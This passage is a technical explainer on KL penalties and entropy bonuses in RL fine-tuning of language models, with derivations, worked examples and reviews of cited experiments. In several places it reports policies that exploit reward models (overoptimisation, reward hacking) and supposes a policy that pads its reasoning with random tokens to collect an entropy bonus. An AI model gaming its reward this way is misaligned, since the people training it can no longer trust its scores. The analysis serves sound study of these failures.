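$$\nabla(\rho_t\,K3)=\rho_t\Big(\ell+\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi}-1\Big)\nabla\log\pi+\rho_t\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi}\Big)\nabla\log\pi=\rho_t\,\ell\,\nabla\log\pi$$

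The terms that reversed the direction cancel, leaving the correct token-level gradient. This works even on the first step of a batch, when $\rho_t$ equals 1, because the gradient of $\rho_t$ is not zero. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses the same method for fresh responses, multiplying K3 by the ratio of the policy's probability to a frozen copy of that probability.

DeepSeek said it made the change to improve stability. Suppose the policy gives a token probability 0.0001 and the reference model gives it 0.1. When the policy samples that token, plain K3 multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by 1 − 1,000 = −999. The corrected version multiplies it by the log-ratio, −6.9, times $\rho_t$. DeepSeek reported that the large weights made updates noisy and degraded the quality of later samples. It also reported that some domains, such as mathematics, do better with a weak KL penalty or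 none.

The report calls its corrected estimate unbiased, which is true of each token given the text before it. The correction does not restore the penalties on later tokens or account for the preceding text having been sampled from $\pi_{old}$. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* notes that an unbiased correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens up to the current one. That product is hard to use in long responses because it varies widely. If each token's log-probability changes by about 0.05 in a random direction, the changes over 1,000 tokens typically add up to about 1.6 in either direction, which makes the product about 5 or 1/5.

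Shah and colleagues also tested their four configurations in this setting, using software that generates responses while the policy is still training, so the responses come from a policy several updates old. None of the four gives an unbiased gradient under these conditions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward, or no KL penalty. In a repeat of the test with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, the same two configurations were stable, and K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss on every evaluation.

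## What an entropy bonus asks of a model that writes sequences

Some RLHF systems add an entropy bonus to the KL penalty to keep the policy from settling on a few tokens too early. The entropy of a distribution is the average negative log-probability of its outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. A language model has an entropy for each next token and another for whole responses, and rewarding one generally leads to a different policy than rewarding the other.

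### From function optimisation to PPO

Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used variants of plain policy gradient to search for the optima of several functions. One variant also maximised the policy's entropy and did especially well on problems with a hierarchical structure. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applied the technique to deep networks. It added the gradient of the policy's entropy in the current state to the policy gradient, and reported that this improved exploration by discouraging the policy from becoming deterministic before it had found a good solution.

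In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues made the bonus an optional term of the objective:

$$L_t=L_t^{CLIP}-c_1L_t^{VF}+\alpha\,H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

Here $L_t^{VF}$ is the value network's squared error, $c_1$ is its weight, $H$ is entropy, and $α$ is the entropy coefficient. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" sets $α$ to 0.01 for Atari games and omits the bonus in its comparison on simulated robots. In RLHF, the same term rewards the entropy of the next-token distribution.

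### Token entropy and sequence entropy

The token entropy in one context and the sequence entropy for one prompt are

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)=-\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. The chain rule connects them. Minus the log-probability of a response is a sum with one term per token, and the average of each term, given the text before it, is the token entropy at that point. Therefore

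$$H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t\right]$$

In the toy example, the optimal policy's token entropy is 0.490 at the first token, 0.365 after A and 0.693 after B. The policy writes A with probability 0.807, so the expected sum of the token entropies is 0.490 + 0.807 × 0.365 + 0.193 × 0.693 = 0.918. Computing the entropy directly from the four response probabilities also gives 0.918.

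Token entropy is never negative, so a longer response can have a higher total entropy. If every token has an entropy of 1, the total is 50 for a 50-token response and 100 for a 100-token response. With α = 0.01, the longer response gets an extra bonus equivalent to half a point of score.

Researchers already knew this effect from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which makes entropy part of the goal. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) describes an agent that maximises the expected sum, over all steps, of its reward plus α times its entropy. For a language model without discounting, that sum is the expected score plus α times the sequence entropy.

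*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows how such a goal can discourage an agent from finishing. The agent started at one end of a chain of five positions and received a reward of -0.05 for every step until it reached the other end. With the entropy weight fixed at 0.2, moving at random added about 0.14 per step, a net gain of 0.09, and the agent hardly ever finished. In a walking task, a simulated robot did the splits and stayed on the ground, which made the episode longer and gave it more entropy reward.

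### The entropy already inside the KL penalty

The KL divergence is an average of log π minus log π_ref, and the two parts have names of their own:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})=\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{cross-entropy}}-\underbrace{H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

For one prompt, the sequence objective is therefore

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\,H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

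The KL-penalized objective already contains a sequence-entropy bonus of weight β, which explains why Ziegler and colleagues listed "entropy bonus" among the purposes of their penalty. The middle term rewards text that the reference model finds likely. For the half-trained policy in the toy example, the cross-entropy is 1.386 and the entropy is 1.250. Their difference is the KL divergence of 0.136 computed earlier.

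The cross-entropy term also keeps the entropy term from rewarding length. When the policy matches the reference model, the two terms cancel in every context, so an extra token adds nothing to the objective. Without the cross-entropy term, the policy's entropy at the extra token would add to the objective.

In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) used several Atari games to compare an entropy bonus with a penalty on the KL divergence from a uniformly random policy. The two differ at each step only by a constant that depends on the number of available actions. The version with the entropy bonus did slightly better than ordinary Q-learning, and the one with the KL penalty did worse. They suggest that the constant may explain the entropy version's advantage, since a positive constant in the reward encourages longer episodes.

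### What a further bonus does to the optimum

Adding a sequence-entropy bonus with coefficient α raises the total weight on entropy to α + β but leaves the weight on the cross-entropy at β. The derivation of $\pi^*$ still works with α + β taken outside the average:

$$J_\alpha(\pi)=-(\alpha+\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\,e^{r(x,y)/(\alpha+\beta)}}\right]$$

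Rescaling the denominator so that it sums to 1 gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*_\alpha(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive the same formula in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, but their α is the total weight on entropy, which is α + β here.

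Raising β to α + β would change the reward's exponent in the same way but leave the exponent on $\pi_{ref}$ at 1. The entropy bonus lowers that exponent, which flattens the reference model's distribution. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the exponent is 5/6. If a sensible response is a million times as likely as a nonsensical one under the reference model, and both get the same score, it is only a hundred thousand times as likely under the optimal policy.

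Even at those odds, nonsensical responses can add up, because they far outnumber sensible ones. Suppose there are 10,000 nonsensical responses for every sensible one, all with the same score. If each sensible response is a million times as likely as each nonsensical one, the nonsense has about 1% of the total probability. If it is a hundred thousand times as likely, the nonsense has about 9%. A reward model that scored nonsense one point lower would make its share negligible again, so the flattening matters most for nonsense that the reward model fails to score lower, which is what the KL penalty is supposed to guard against. Without any KL penalty, β is 0 and the reference model drops out of the formula, which fits the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got when they replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus.

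The effect of a given α depends on β. Below, α is 0.01 and β takes the three values given earlier for TRL, OpenRLHF and verl.

| β | Exponent on π_ref | A preference of a million to one becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5/6 | 100,000 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1/2 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 1/11 | 3.5 to 1 |

A coefficient that looks small beside the rewards can therefore remove most of the reference model's influence.

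The bonus on length also affects the optimal policy. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to end the response or write a token that leads to 100 more, each chosen with equal probability from three options. If all the resulting responses have the same score, $\pi^*$ ends the response half the time, as the reference model does. Adding the entropy bonus, with β = 0.05 and α = 0.01, makes the optimal odds of continuing about 90 million to one. The continuation has an entropy of 100 × log 3, or about 110, so the bonus adds 1.1 points. Dividing 1.1 by α + β = 0.06 gives the logarithm of those odds.

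Slocum and colleagues describe the flattening as a temperature. Since $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{ref}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the new optimum is proportional to $\pi^*$ raised to the power β/(α+β). This is the same as sampling whole responses from $\pi^*$ at a temperature of 1 + α/β, or 1.2 in the example with β = 0.05 and α = 0.01. The order of responses by probability stays the same. Ordinary temperature sampling can change that order because it rescales each next-token distribution separately.

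*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the flattening as an advantage. In the notation used here, the log-ratio of the new optimum to the reference model is

$$\log\frac{\pi^*_\alpha(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\log\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)-\log Z_\alpha(x)$$

where $Z_\alpha(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The middle term raises responses that the reference model finds unlikely. The paper argues that this counteracts a "rich-get-richer" dynamic and preserves diversity among correct solutions. But the term contains no reward. It raises an unlikely wrong solution by as much as an equally unlikely right one, and only the reward term can tell them apart.

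### Why PPO's usual bonus is different

PPO differentiates the token entropy in the contexts that the policy has already visited, and treats those contexts as fixed. Sequence entropy also depends on which contexts the policy reaches, so the product rule gives its gradient a second part:

$$\nabla_\theta H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta H_t\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}H_s\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

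The second part credits each token with the entropy of the contexts it leads to. PPO's usual bonus leaves it out, just as a token-level KL loss leaves out the penalties on later tokens. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel pointed out in 2017 that the estimators then in common use had this omission. They compared the entropy term to a penalty for mental effort, with the usual estimator counting only the immediate effort. Yu and colleagues call the term that regularises one step an "entropy cost" and entropy that enters the return an "entropy reward".

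The part that PPO keeps acts on one distribution at a time. If $z_v$ is the network's raw output for token v (its logit), then

$$\frac{\partial H_t}{\partial z_v}=-\pi_v\big(\log\pi_v+H_t\big)$$

The bonus raises the logit of every token with a probability below $e^{-H_t}$ and lowers the others. At the first token of the half-trained policy, $e^{-H_t}$ is 0.51, so the bonus lowers A's probability from 0.6 and raises B's from 0.4.

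Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025) print this formula without the minus sign in *Token-Level Policy Optimization*. They use it to argue that an entropy bonus conflicts with the policy gradient when a token's advantage is positive and supports it when the advantage is negative. With the correct sign, the bonus conflicts with the policy gradient when the reward makes a likely token more likely or an unlikely token less likely, and supports it otherwise.

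A small example without any reward or KL penalty shows how much the second part can matter. Token A ends the response. Token B leads to one more token, with four possibilities, so there are five possible responses. Let p be the probability of B. Both bonuses make the four continuations equally likely, and the sequence entropy is then

$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+p\log 4$$

This is largest at p = 0.8, where all five responses have probability 0.2. The usual bonus omits the last term when it updates the first token, so it pushes p toward 0.5.

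| Bonus | A | B | Each continuation of B | Sequence entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sequence entropy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| PPO's usual bonus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.386 |

A policy trained with the usual bonus produces the one-token response, A, four times as often as any other response. Ordinary temperature sampling also favors A. If all five responses start out equally likely, a token-level temperature of 2 raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.33, and higher temperatures bring it closer to 0.5. A temperature applied to whole responses would leave all five at 0.2.

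The omission can also mislead someone who monitors entropy during training. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the entropy of the first token by 0.193 but raises the expected entropy of the second by 0.416, because the policy reaches the varied context more often, so the sequence entropy rises by 0.223. Lin and colleagues similarly split the change in entropy into a shift in the contexts visited and a change within each context, then drop the shift as an approximation. They acknowledge that this is hard to justify for long chains of reasoning, where an update can greatly change the later text.

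How much the two bonuses differ depends on how much the later entropy varies between choices. In the original toy example, the later entropy is at most log 2 after either opening. With β = 1 and α = 0.2, the optimal probability of A is 0.759 under a sequence-entropy bonus and 0.767 under the usual bonus.

In the example with 100 further tokens, the difference is very large. The usual bonus leaves the odds of continuing at 1 to 1, because the choice between ending and continuing is already even, as are all the later choices. Ignoring later entropy thus removes the direct incentive to write more, but the bonus can still affect length. The end token is one entry in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so where the response should end, the bonus moves probability from that token to all the others.

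The usual bonus also flattens the reference model. Suppose the KL penalty is in the reward, where its gradient is exact, and the entropy bonus is in the loss. Training then comes to rest when, in every context,

$$\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{ref}(v\mid x,y_{<t})^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(v)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

where Q(v) is the expected score after token v minus the later KL penalties. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.01, a preference of a million to one between two tokens with equal Q again falls to a hundred thousand to one. Such a system counts later entropy at weight β, through the KL penalty, but omits it from the bonus. So no single sequence-level objective with entropy weight α + β describes what it maximises.

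### Moving the bonus into the reward

To train on sequence entropy, a developer can add $-\alpha\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ to the reward of each sampled token and treat it as a number, as PPO treats the log-ratio. With the KL penalty, the per-token reward becomes

$$r_t=\beta\log\pi_{ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-(\alpha+\beta)\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,r(x,y)$$

As with the KL penalty, the part of the gradient that comes from differentiating the recorded number averages to zero, which leaves

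$$\nabla_\theta H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is a policy gradient with $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ as the reward, so each token gets credit for its own term and all later ones.

In the five-response example at p = 0.5 with α = 1, the return for A is −log 0.5, or 0.693. The return for B is the same amount plus log 4 from its continuation, or 2.079. B therefore has a positive advantage and its probability rises. At p = 0.8, the return is −log 0.2 for A and −log 0.8 + log 4 for B. Both equal 1.609, so the advantages are zero and training stops at the correct value of p.

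Schulman, Chen and Abbeel use a less noisy variant. For later tokens, they add the entropy of the token distribution to the return instead of the sampled −log π, whose average is that entropy. For the current token, they differentiate the entropy directly. PPO's usual bonus already requires computing the entropy in each context, so including it in the return adds little computation. The value network must then learn to predict later entropy as well as later rewards.

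Other methods pass the same information back from token to token. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) looks for next-token distributions that together reproduce a given distribution over whole sequences, in which probability grows exponentially with reward. It finds that each token's score must include the future return and satisfy a recursion that runs back from the end of the sequence. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) applies a similar recursion to agents whose actions span many tokens, and reports a proof that optimising token by token is consistent with optimising whole actions.

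*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) works with whole responses instead. It multiplies the gradient of every token in a response by the same recorded weight, $r(x,y)\,(1+\log\pi(y\mid x))$, where r is the response's reward. A response with zero reward contributes nothing, so the method doesn't spread probability over wrong answers merely because they are unlikely. The 1 would contribute zero on average to an ordinary entropy gradient, but it matters here because r varies between responses. According to the paper, dividing the log-probability by the response's length would define a different quantity, and the gradient is exact only for responses from the current policy.

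The evidence on whether later entropy helps is mixed, and most of it comes from games and simulated robots. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel trained Atari agents for 320 million frames with an entropy weight of 0.01. Including later entropy in the return did as well as the usual bonus, or possibly better, even though the other settings had been tuned for the usual bonus. Yu and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments on continuous control and found that entropy in the return helped little and sometimes hurt. They recommend either keeping only the one-step term or subtracting the running average of the entropy in the return, so that it does not reward longer episodes.

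### An aid to exploration or part of the goal

The usual reason for an entropy bonus in PPO is exploration. A policy learns only from the responses it samples, so it can't learn that a response is good if it has stopped producing it. If exploration is the goal, the developer still wants $\pi^*$, so the bonus should lead to the same optimal policy, even if it distorts the gradient during training.

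With a constant α, neither form of the bonus passes, since both flatten the reference model and the reward throughout training. The distortion shrinks as α approaches zero. At β = 0.05, reducing α from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the preference for sense over nonsense from 100,000 to one to about 760,000 to one. A bonus that fades to zero can therefore pass if training then continues long enough to undo its effects, which may take a while. In the walking task of Yu and colleagues, the entropy reward had decayed after about 1.2 million steps, but at 2 million the robot was still recovering from its habit of doing the splits.

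The benefit for exploration is also limited when the policy starts from a good language model. With the exponent of 5/6, odds of 10,000 to one against a good response become about 2,150 to one, so the policy produces it 4.6 times as often. Equally unlikely bad responses increase by the same factor. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews results from simulated robots and concludes that the value of an entropy bonus depends on the initial policy and the task. A robot controller usually starts untrained, whereas a supervised fine-tuned model already assigns most of its probability to plausible text, and random departures from such text are mostly errors.

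The other reason to add an entropy bonus is to get varied responses from the finished model. Slocum and colleagues use entropy this way, so that the policy can reflect disagreement among the people whose preferences it learned from, and they note that exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than theirs. The bonus is then part of the goal, and the target is $\pi^*_\alpha$, not $\pi^*$. The token-level rewards should add up to the penalised return plus −α log π(y|x), and the expected gradient should be that of $J_\alpha$. Putting −α log π in the reward passes both tests, but PPO's usual bonus fails the gradient test because it leaves out each token's effect on the entropy of later tokens. $J_\alpha$ must also pass the test about preferences, because a policy can have high entropy either by giving a fair share of probability to each reasonable answer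 or by giving some to a great many poor ones.

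## What entropy bonuses have done in experiments

Entropy usually falls during training, and an entropy bonus can slow or reverse the fall. This does not show that a policy with more entropy gives better responses. The effect on quality seems to depend partly on where the reward comes from. With a learned reward model, extra randomness can lead the policy to text that the reward model overrates. When a program checks the answers, the greater risk is that the policy will stop exploring new solutions.

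### An entropy term in place of the KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, removed the KL penalty and put an entropy term in its place. They trained two Pythia models (open models built for research), with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, on the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues. Their algorithm was RLOO, which has no value network and compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. For a response of T tokens, the reward was

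$$r(x,y)-\frac{\alpha}{T}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Dividing by T makes the term a per-token average, so it doesn't reward longer outputs as a bonus on sequence entropy does. The term also contains no reference model. A string of tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would receive a bonus of 10.8α, while a fluent summary with an average token entropy of 1 would receive about α, and only the reward model's score can make up the difference.

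GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. It chose the supervised starting model's summaries 30–35% of the time, and those from well-behaved runs with a KL penalty 50–55% of the time.

| Model | Learning rate | Result with the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10^{-6}$ | overoptimized at every coefficient |
| 1 billion | $10^{-7}$ | reasonably strong, but about 50% even with a coefficient of 0 |
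| 2.8 billion | $10^{-7}$ | never better than the starting model |
| 2.8 billion | $5\times10^{-8}$ | never better than the starting model |

The KL penalty worked at $10^{-6}$ for both sizes. The second row shows the only success. The low learning rate probably explains it, since the run without any entropy term did about as well.

The entropy term rose during training in the overoptimized runs, while in the good runs it fell and then stayed stable. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes reward hacking worse. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because text that exploits a reward model may have high entropy regardless of what led the policy to it. Their test with the sign reversed, which rewarded low entropy, is better evidence. It prevented overoptimization in the smaller model at $10^{-6}$, where rewarding high entropy had failed, but in the larger model it either stalled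 learning or failed to prevent overoptimization.

In the entropy runs, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grew almost linearly. The two model sizes ended at nearly the same divergence, but only the larger one collapsed, so a divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. Cutting PPO's clipping limit from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 did not help the larger model.

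Their explanation is that a KL penalty lowers the effective reward of samples that are unlikely under the reference model, and an entropy term does not. In effect, they kept the entropy part of the KL penalty and dropped the cross-entropy part. Ziegler and colleagues made the same substitution, and their model produced gibberish. The experiment shows that an entropy bonus can't replace the KL penalty, but they didn't test adding a small bonus to the penalty, which is how a PPO system would normally use one.

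### Why a related method works offline

The study began from a puzzle. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) has no reference model either, yet it performs well. It trains the policy directly on recorded pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or new samples, by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{T_w}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\alpha}{T_l}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

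where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the two responses and γ is a margin, here not a discount factor.

Çağatan and Akgün derive this loss from entropy regularisation. The policy that maximises the expected reward plus α times the sequence entropy is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, so the reward equals α log π plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. They then replace α with α/T and add the margin.

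The cancellation requires the same α for both responses, so the replacement is not strictly valid when their lengths differ. Maximising the length-normalised objective directly gives

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\alpha}{T}\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)+1\big)+\lambda(x)$$

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1 and does cancel. The difference in reward then matches SimPO's apart from an extra $\alpha(1/T_w-1/T_l)$, which is 0.01 for responses of 50 and 100 tokens at α = 1. The connection therefore holds closely for all but very short responses.

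Nearly the same objective therefore works on recorded pairs and fails on fresh samples. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that one reason is the dataset, because training only on recorded responses doesn't lead the policy to new text that a reward model overrates. They suggest the margin as another reason. Direct preference optimization, which trains on the same kind of pairs with a reference model, subtracts the reference model's log-ratio between the two responses. In their runs, the batch average of this log-ratio stayed in a narrow range, so a fixed margin may have a similar effect. However, a batch average can hide large differences between pairs, and a fixed margin treats easy and hard pairs alike.

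Offline training can also overoptimize. The 1-billion-parameter model trained with SimPO at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ overoptimized at every margin, and more so at larger margins. It did much better at $2\times10^{-7}$. A low learning rate can't be the whole explanation, since one successful SimPO configuration for Llama 3 uses a higher rate than direct preference optimization does.

### Rewards that a program checks

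Most other experiments train models on mathematics or similar problems and reward a correct final answer. Entropy results may not carry over between this setting and RLHF, because many recipes here have no KL penalty, responses can run to thousands of tokens, and strange text gets no reward unless it ends in the right answer.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, asks why the bonus helps so much in games and robotics and so little here. The first result in the paper is that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's sequence entropy. A policy with almost no entropy therefore has almost nothing left to learn from its own samples, whether its answers are right or wrong. (The converse doesn't follow, since a policy can have plenty of entropy and still get no useful gradient.)

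The second result bounds how far a policy trained with a bonus can fall short of the best achievable reward:

$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\alpha C}+\alpha\big(T\log V-\log N\big)$$

Here ε is the size of the remaining gradient, C depends on the policy, T is the maximum length, V is the size of the vocabulary, and N is the number of optimal responses. Without a bonus, the corresponding bound shrinks in proportion to ε, so the first term is an improvement once ε is small. The drawback is the second term, which grows with the number of possible responses and shrinks with the number of optimal ones. An Atari game has a handful of actions at each step, while a language model has a hundred thousand or more, few of them useful.

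The bound gives only the direction of the effect. With α = 0.002, 3,072 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the second term is about 73 before subtracting the part for N, while the reward for a correct answer is only 1. The actual loss of reward could be far smaller. A policy able to answer correctly without reasoning could write 3,000 random tokens, collect nearly all of the entropy bonus, and still end with the correct answer. Making the last ten tokens deterministic would lower its bonus by 0.24 and raise its reward by 1. It would lose almost no reward, but its reasoning would be worthless. The theory also credits each token with the entropy of later tokens, while PPO's usual bonus omits that later entropy.

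A synthetic test by Shen supports the argument about sparse answers. The test was a one-step problem with 100,000 actions, of which 500 earned a reward of 0.2 and between 1 and 15 earned a reward of 1. The usual entropy bonus helped when there were 10 or 15 optimal actions, but stopped helping as they became rarer.

### Clamped entropy with an adaptive coefficient

Shen proposes AEnt, which computes entropy over only the more probable tokens in each context. If $K_t$ is the set that remains after removing the least probable fraction p of the vocabulary, the clamped entropy is

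$$\tilde H_t=-\sum_{v\in K_t}\tilde\pi_v\log\tilde\pi_v,\qquad \tilde\pi_v=\frac{\pi_v}{\sum_{u\in K_t}\pi_u}$$

The bonus then spreads probability among plausible tokens and applies no direct push to the rest.

The algorithm also adapts the coefficient α. When the clamped entropy is below a lower limit, it raises α in proportion to the gap, and when the clamped entropy is above an upper limit, it lowers α. In one experiment, the limits were 0.15 and 0.24, and the starting α and the adjustment rate were both 0.002. An entropy of 0.10 would therefore raise α by 0.0001, or 5% of its starting value, at each step.

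Shen compared AEnt with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus the usual bonus. Averaging the published scores over the six mathematics benchmarks gives these percentages:

| Model and training problems | GRPO | With the usual bonus | With AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OpenR1-Math | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 51.4 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

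The usual bonus added less than one point in each setting, and AEnt added between 1.8 and 2.9. Some of the individual differences are very small. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 questions, each attempted four times, so AEnt's 2.5-point lead over GRPO in the first setting amounts to three more correct answers out of 120. Shen also chose each method's checkpoint by its average test score, which inflates every method's scores.

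The usual bonus did save time in the first setting. GRPO took 57 GPU-hours to reach its best score, while the run with the usual bonus passed that score after 49 and the AEnt run after 35. After about 175 steps, GRPO had lost most of its entropy, and the entropy of the run with a fixed bonus began to fluctuate widely. Both runs stopped improving around then, while AEnt's score kept rising.

It is less clear which part of AEnt produces the gain. In the language-model experiments, p was 0.25 or 0.33, so at least two thirds of the vocabulary remained. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, removing a third lowers the maximum possible entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5. The removed tokens have very small probabilities, and the usual bonus pushes such tokens only weakly anyway. In the synthetic test, by contrast, p was at least 0.98. In the one comparison Shen reports, replacing the adaptive coefficient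 with a constant left test scores about the same but made responses longer and more repetitive.

### Why entropy falls without a bonus

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training in many runs without any entropy control, and that performance levelled off as it ran out. They fitted the relation

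$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

between performance R and entropy H, with constants a and b. When the entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its ceiling, b − a.

Their explanation is a covariance. Entropy falls when the tokens that the policy already favours also tend to have the higher advantages, and they measured a mostly positive covariance throughout training. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give the effect of one sampled token. For a small step of size η on a token with advantage A, the entropy in that context changes by about

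$$\Delta H_t\approx-\eta A\,\big(S(y_t)-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi}[S(v)]\big),\qquad S(v)=\pi_v\,(H_t+\log\pi_v)$$

The score S(v) is positive when a token's probability is above $e^{-H_t}$, which is also the threshold above which an entropy bonus lowers the token's logit.

In the toy example's half-trained policy, A has probability 0.6 and an advantage of +0.401, and B has probability 0.4 and an advantage of −0.601. If the policy samples A, the update makes A more likely and lowers the entropy by 0.031η. If it samples B, the update makes B less likely and lowers the entropy by 0.070η. Both updates widen the gap between the two probabilities. If B were the better opening, both would raise the entropy until the two tokens were equally likely.

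A fall in entropy can therefore be part of successful training. In the toy example, the reference model has a sequence entropy of 1.386 and $\pi^*$ has 0.918, so training must remove about a third of the entropy to reach $\pi^*$. With no KL penalty and a single best response, the optimal entropy is zero. Losing entropy is a problem when it happens before the policy has found the best responses.

How quickly entropy falls depends on the algorithm and even on rounding. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Entropy fell by nearly 90% with GRPO, which made several updates on each batch, and by considerably less with RLOO, which made one. They also found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to a coarse 16-bit format,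 which makes PPO's probability ratios slightly too large on average. As a result, the ratios for rare tokens whose probability should increase reach the upper clipping limit too soon. When they removed this rounding and trained in a finer 16-bit format, one algorithm's entropy rose in a setting where it had previously collapsed.

### Changing the updates instead

If particular updates reduce entropy, a developer can change those updates instead of adding a bonus to the objective. The simplest way is to adjust PPO's clipping limits. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token with probability 0.01 gains nothing from rising above 0.012 within a batch, but a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. The upper limit therefore holds back rare tokens in good responses, while the lower limit keeps rare tokens in bad responses from disappearing.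 *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests both limits by disabling each in turn, and concludes that suitable limits can prevent collapse without a bonus or a KL penalty. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28 to prevent collapse. Petrenko and colleagues vary it between 1.2 and 1.32, raising it when entropy is below its starting value and lowering it when entropy is above.

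Other methods act on individual tokens. Cui and colleagues identify the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method discards the gradient of a small share of these tokens, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. This penalty differs from the one in the sequence objective because it applies only to selected tokens. Wang and colleagues discard tokens whose score S is unusually far from the average, and they apply this mainly to incorrect responses.

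Petrenko and colleagues also propose REPO, which changes the advantage itself:

$$A'_t=A_t-\zeta\,|A_t|\,\big(\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+H_t\big)$$

The experiments used this version. With ζ = 0.05 and a context with entropy 0.5, it raises the advantage of a token with probability 0.001 from 1 to 1.32 in a correct response and from −1 to −0.68 in an incorrect one. For a token with probability 0.9, it lowers the advantages to 0.98 and −1.02. The algorithm doubles or halves ζ to keep the entropy near its starting value, and it can make ζ negative if the entropy climbs too high.

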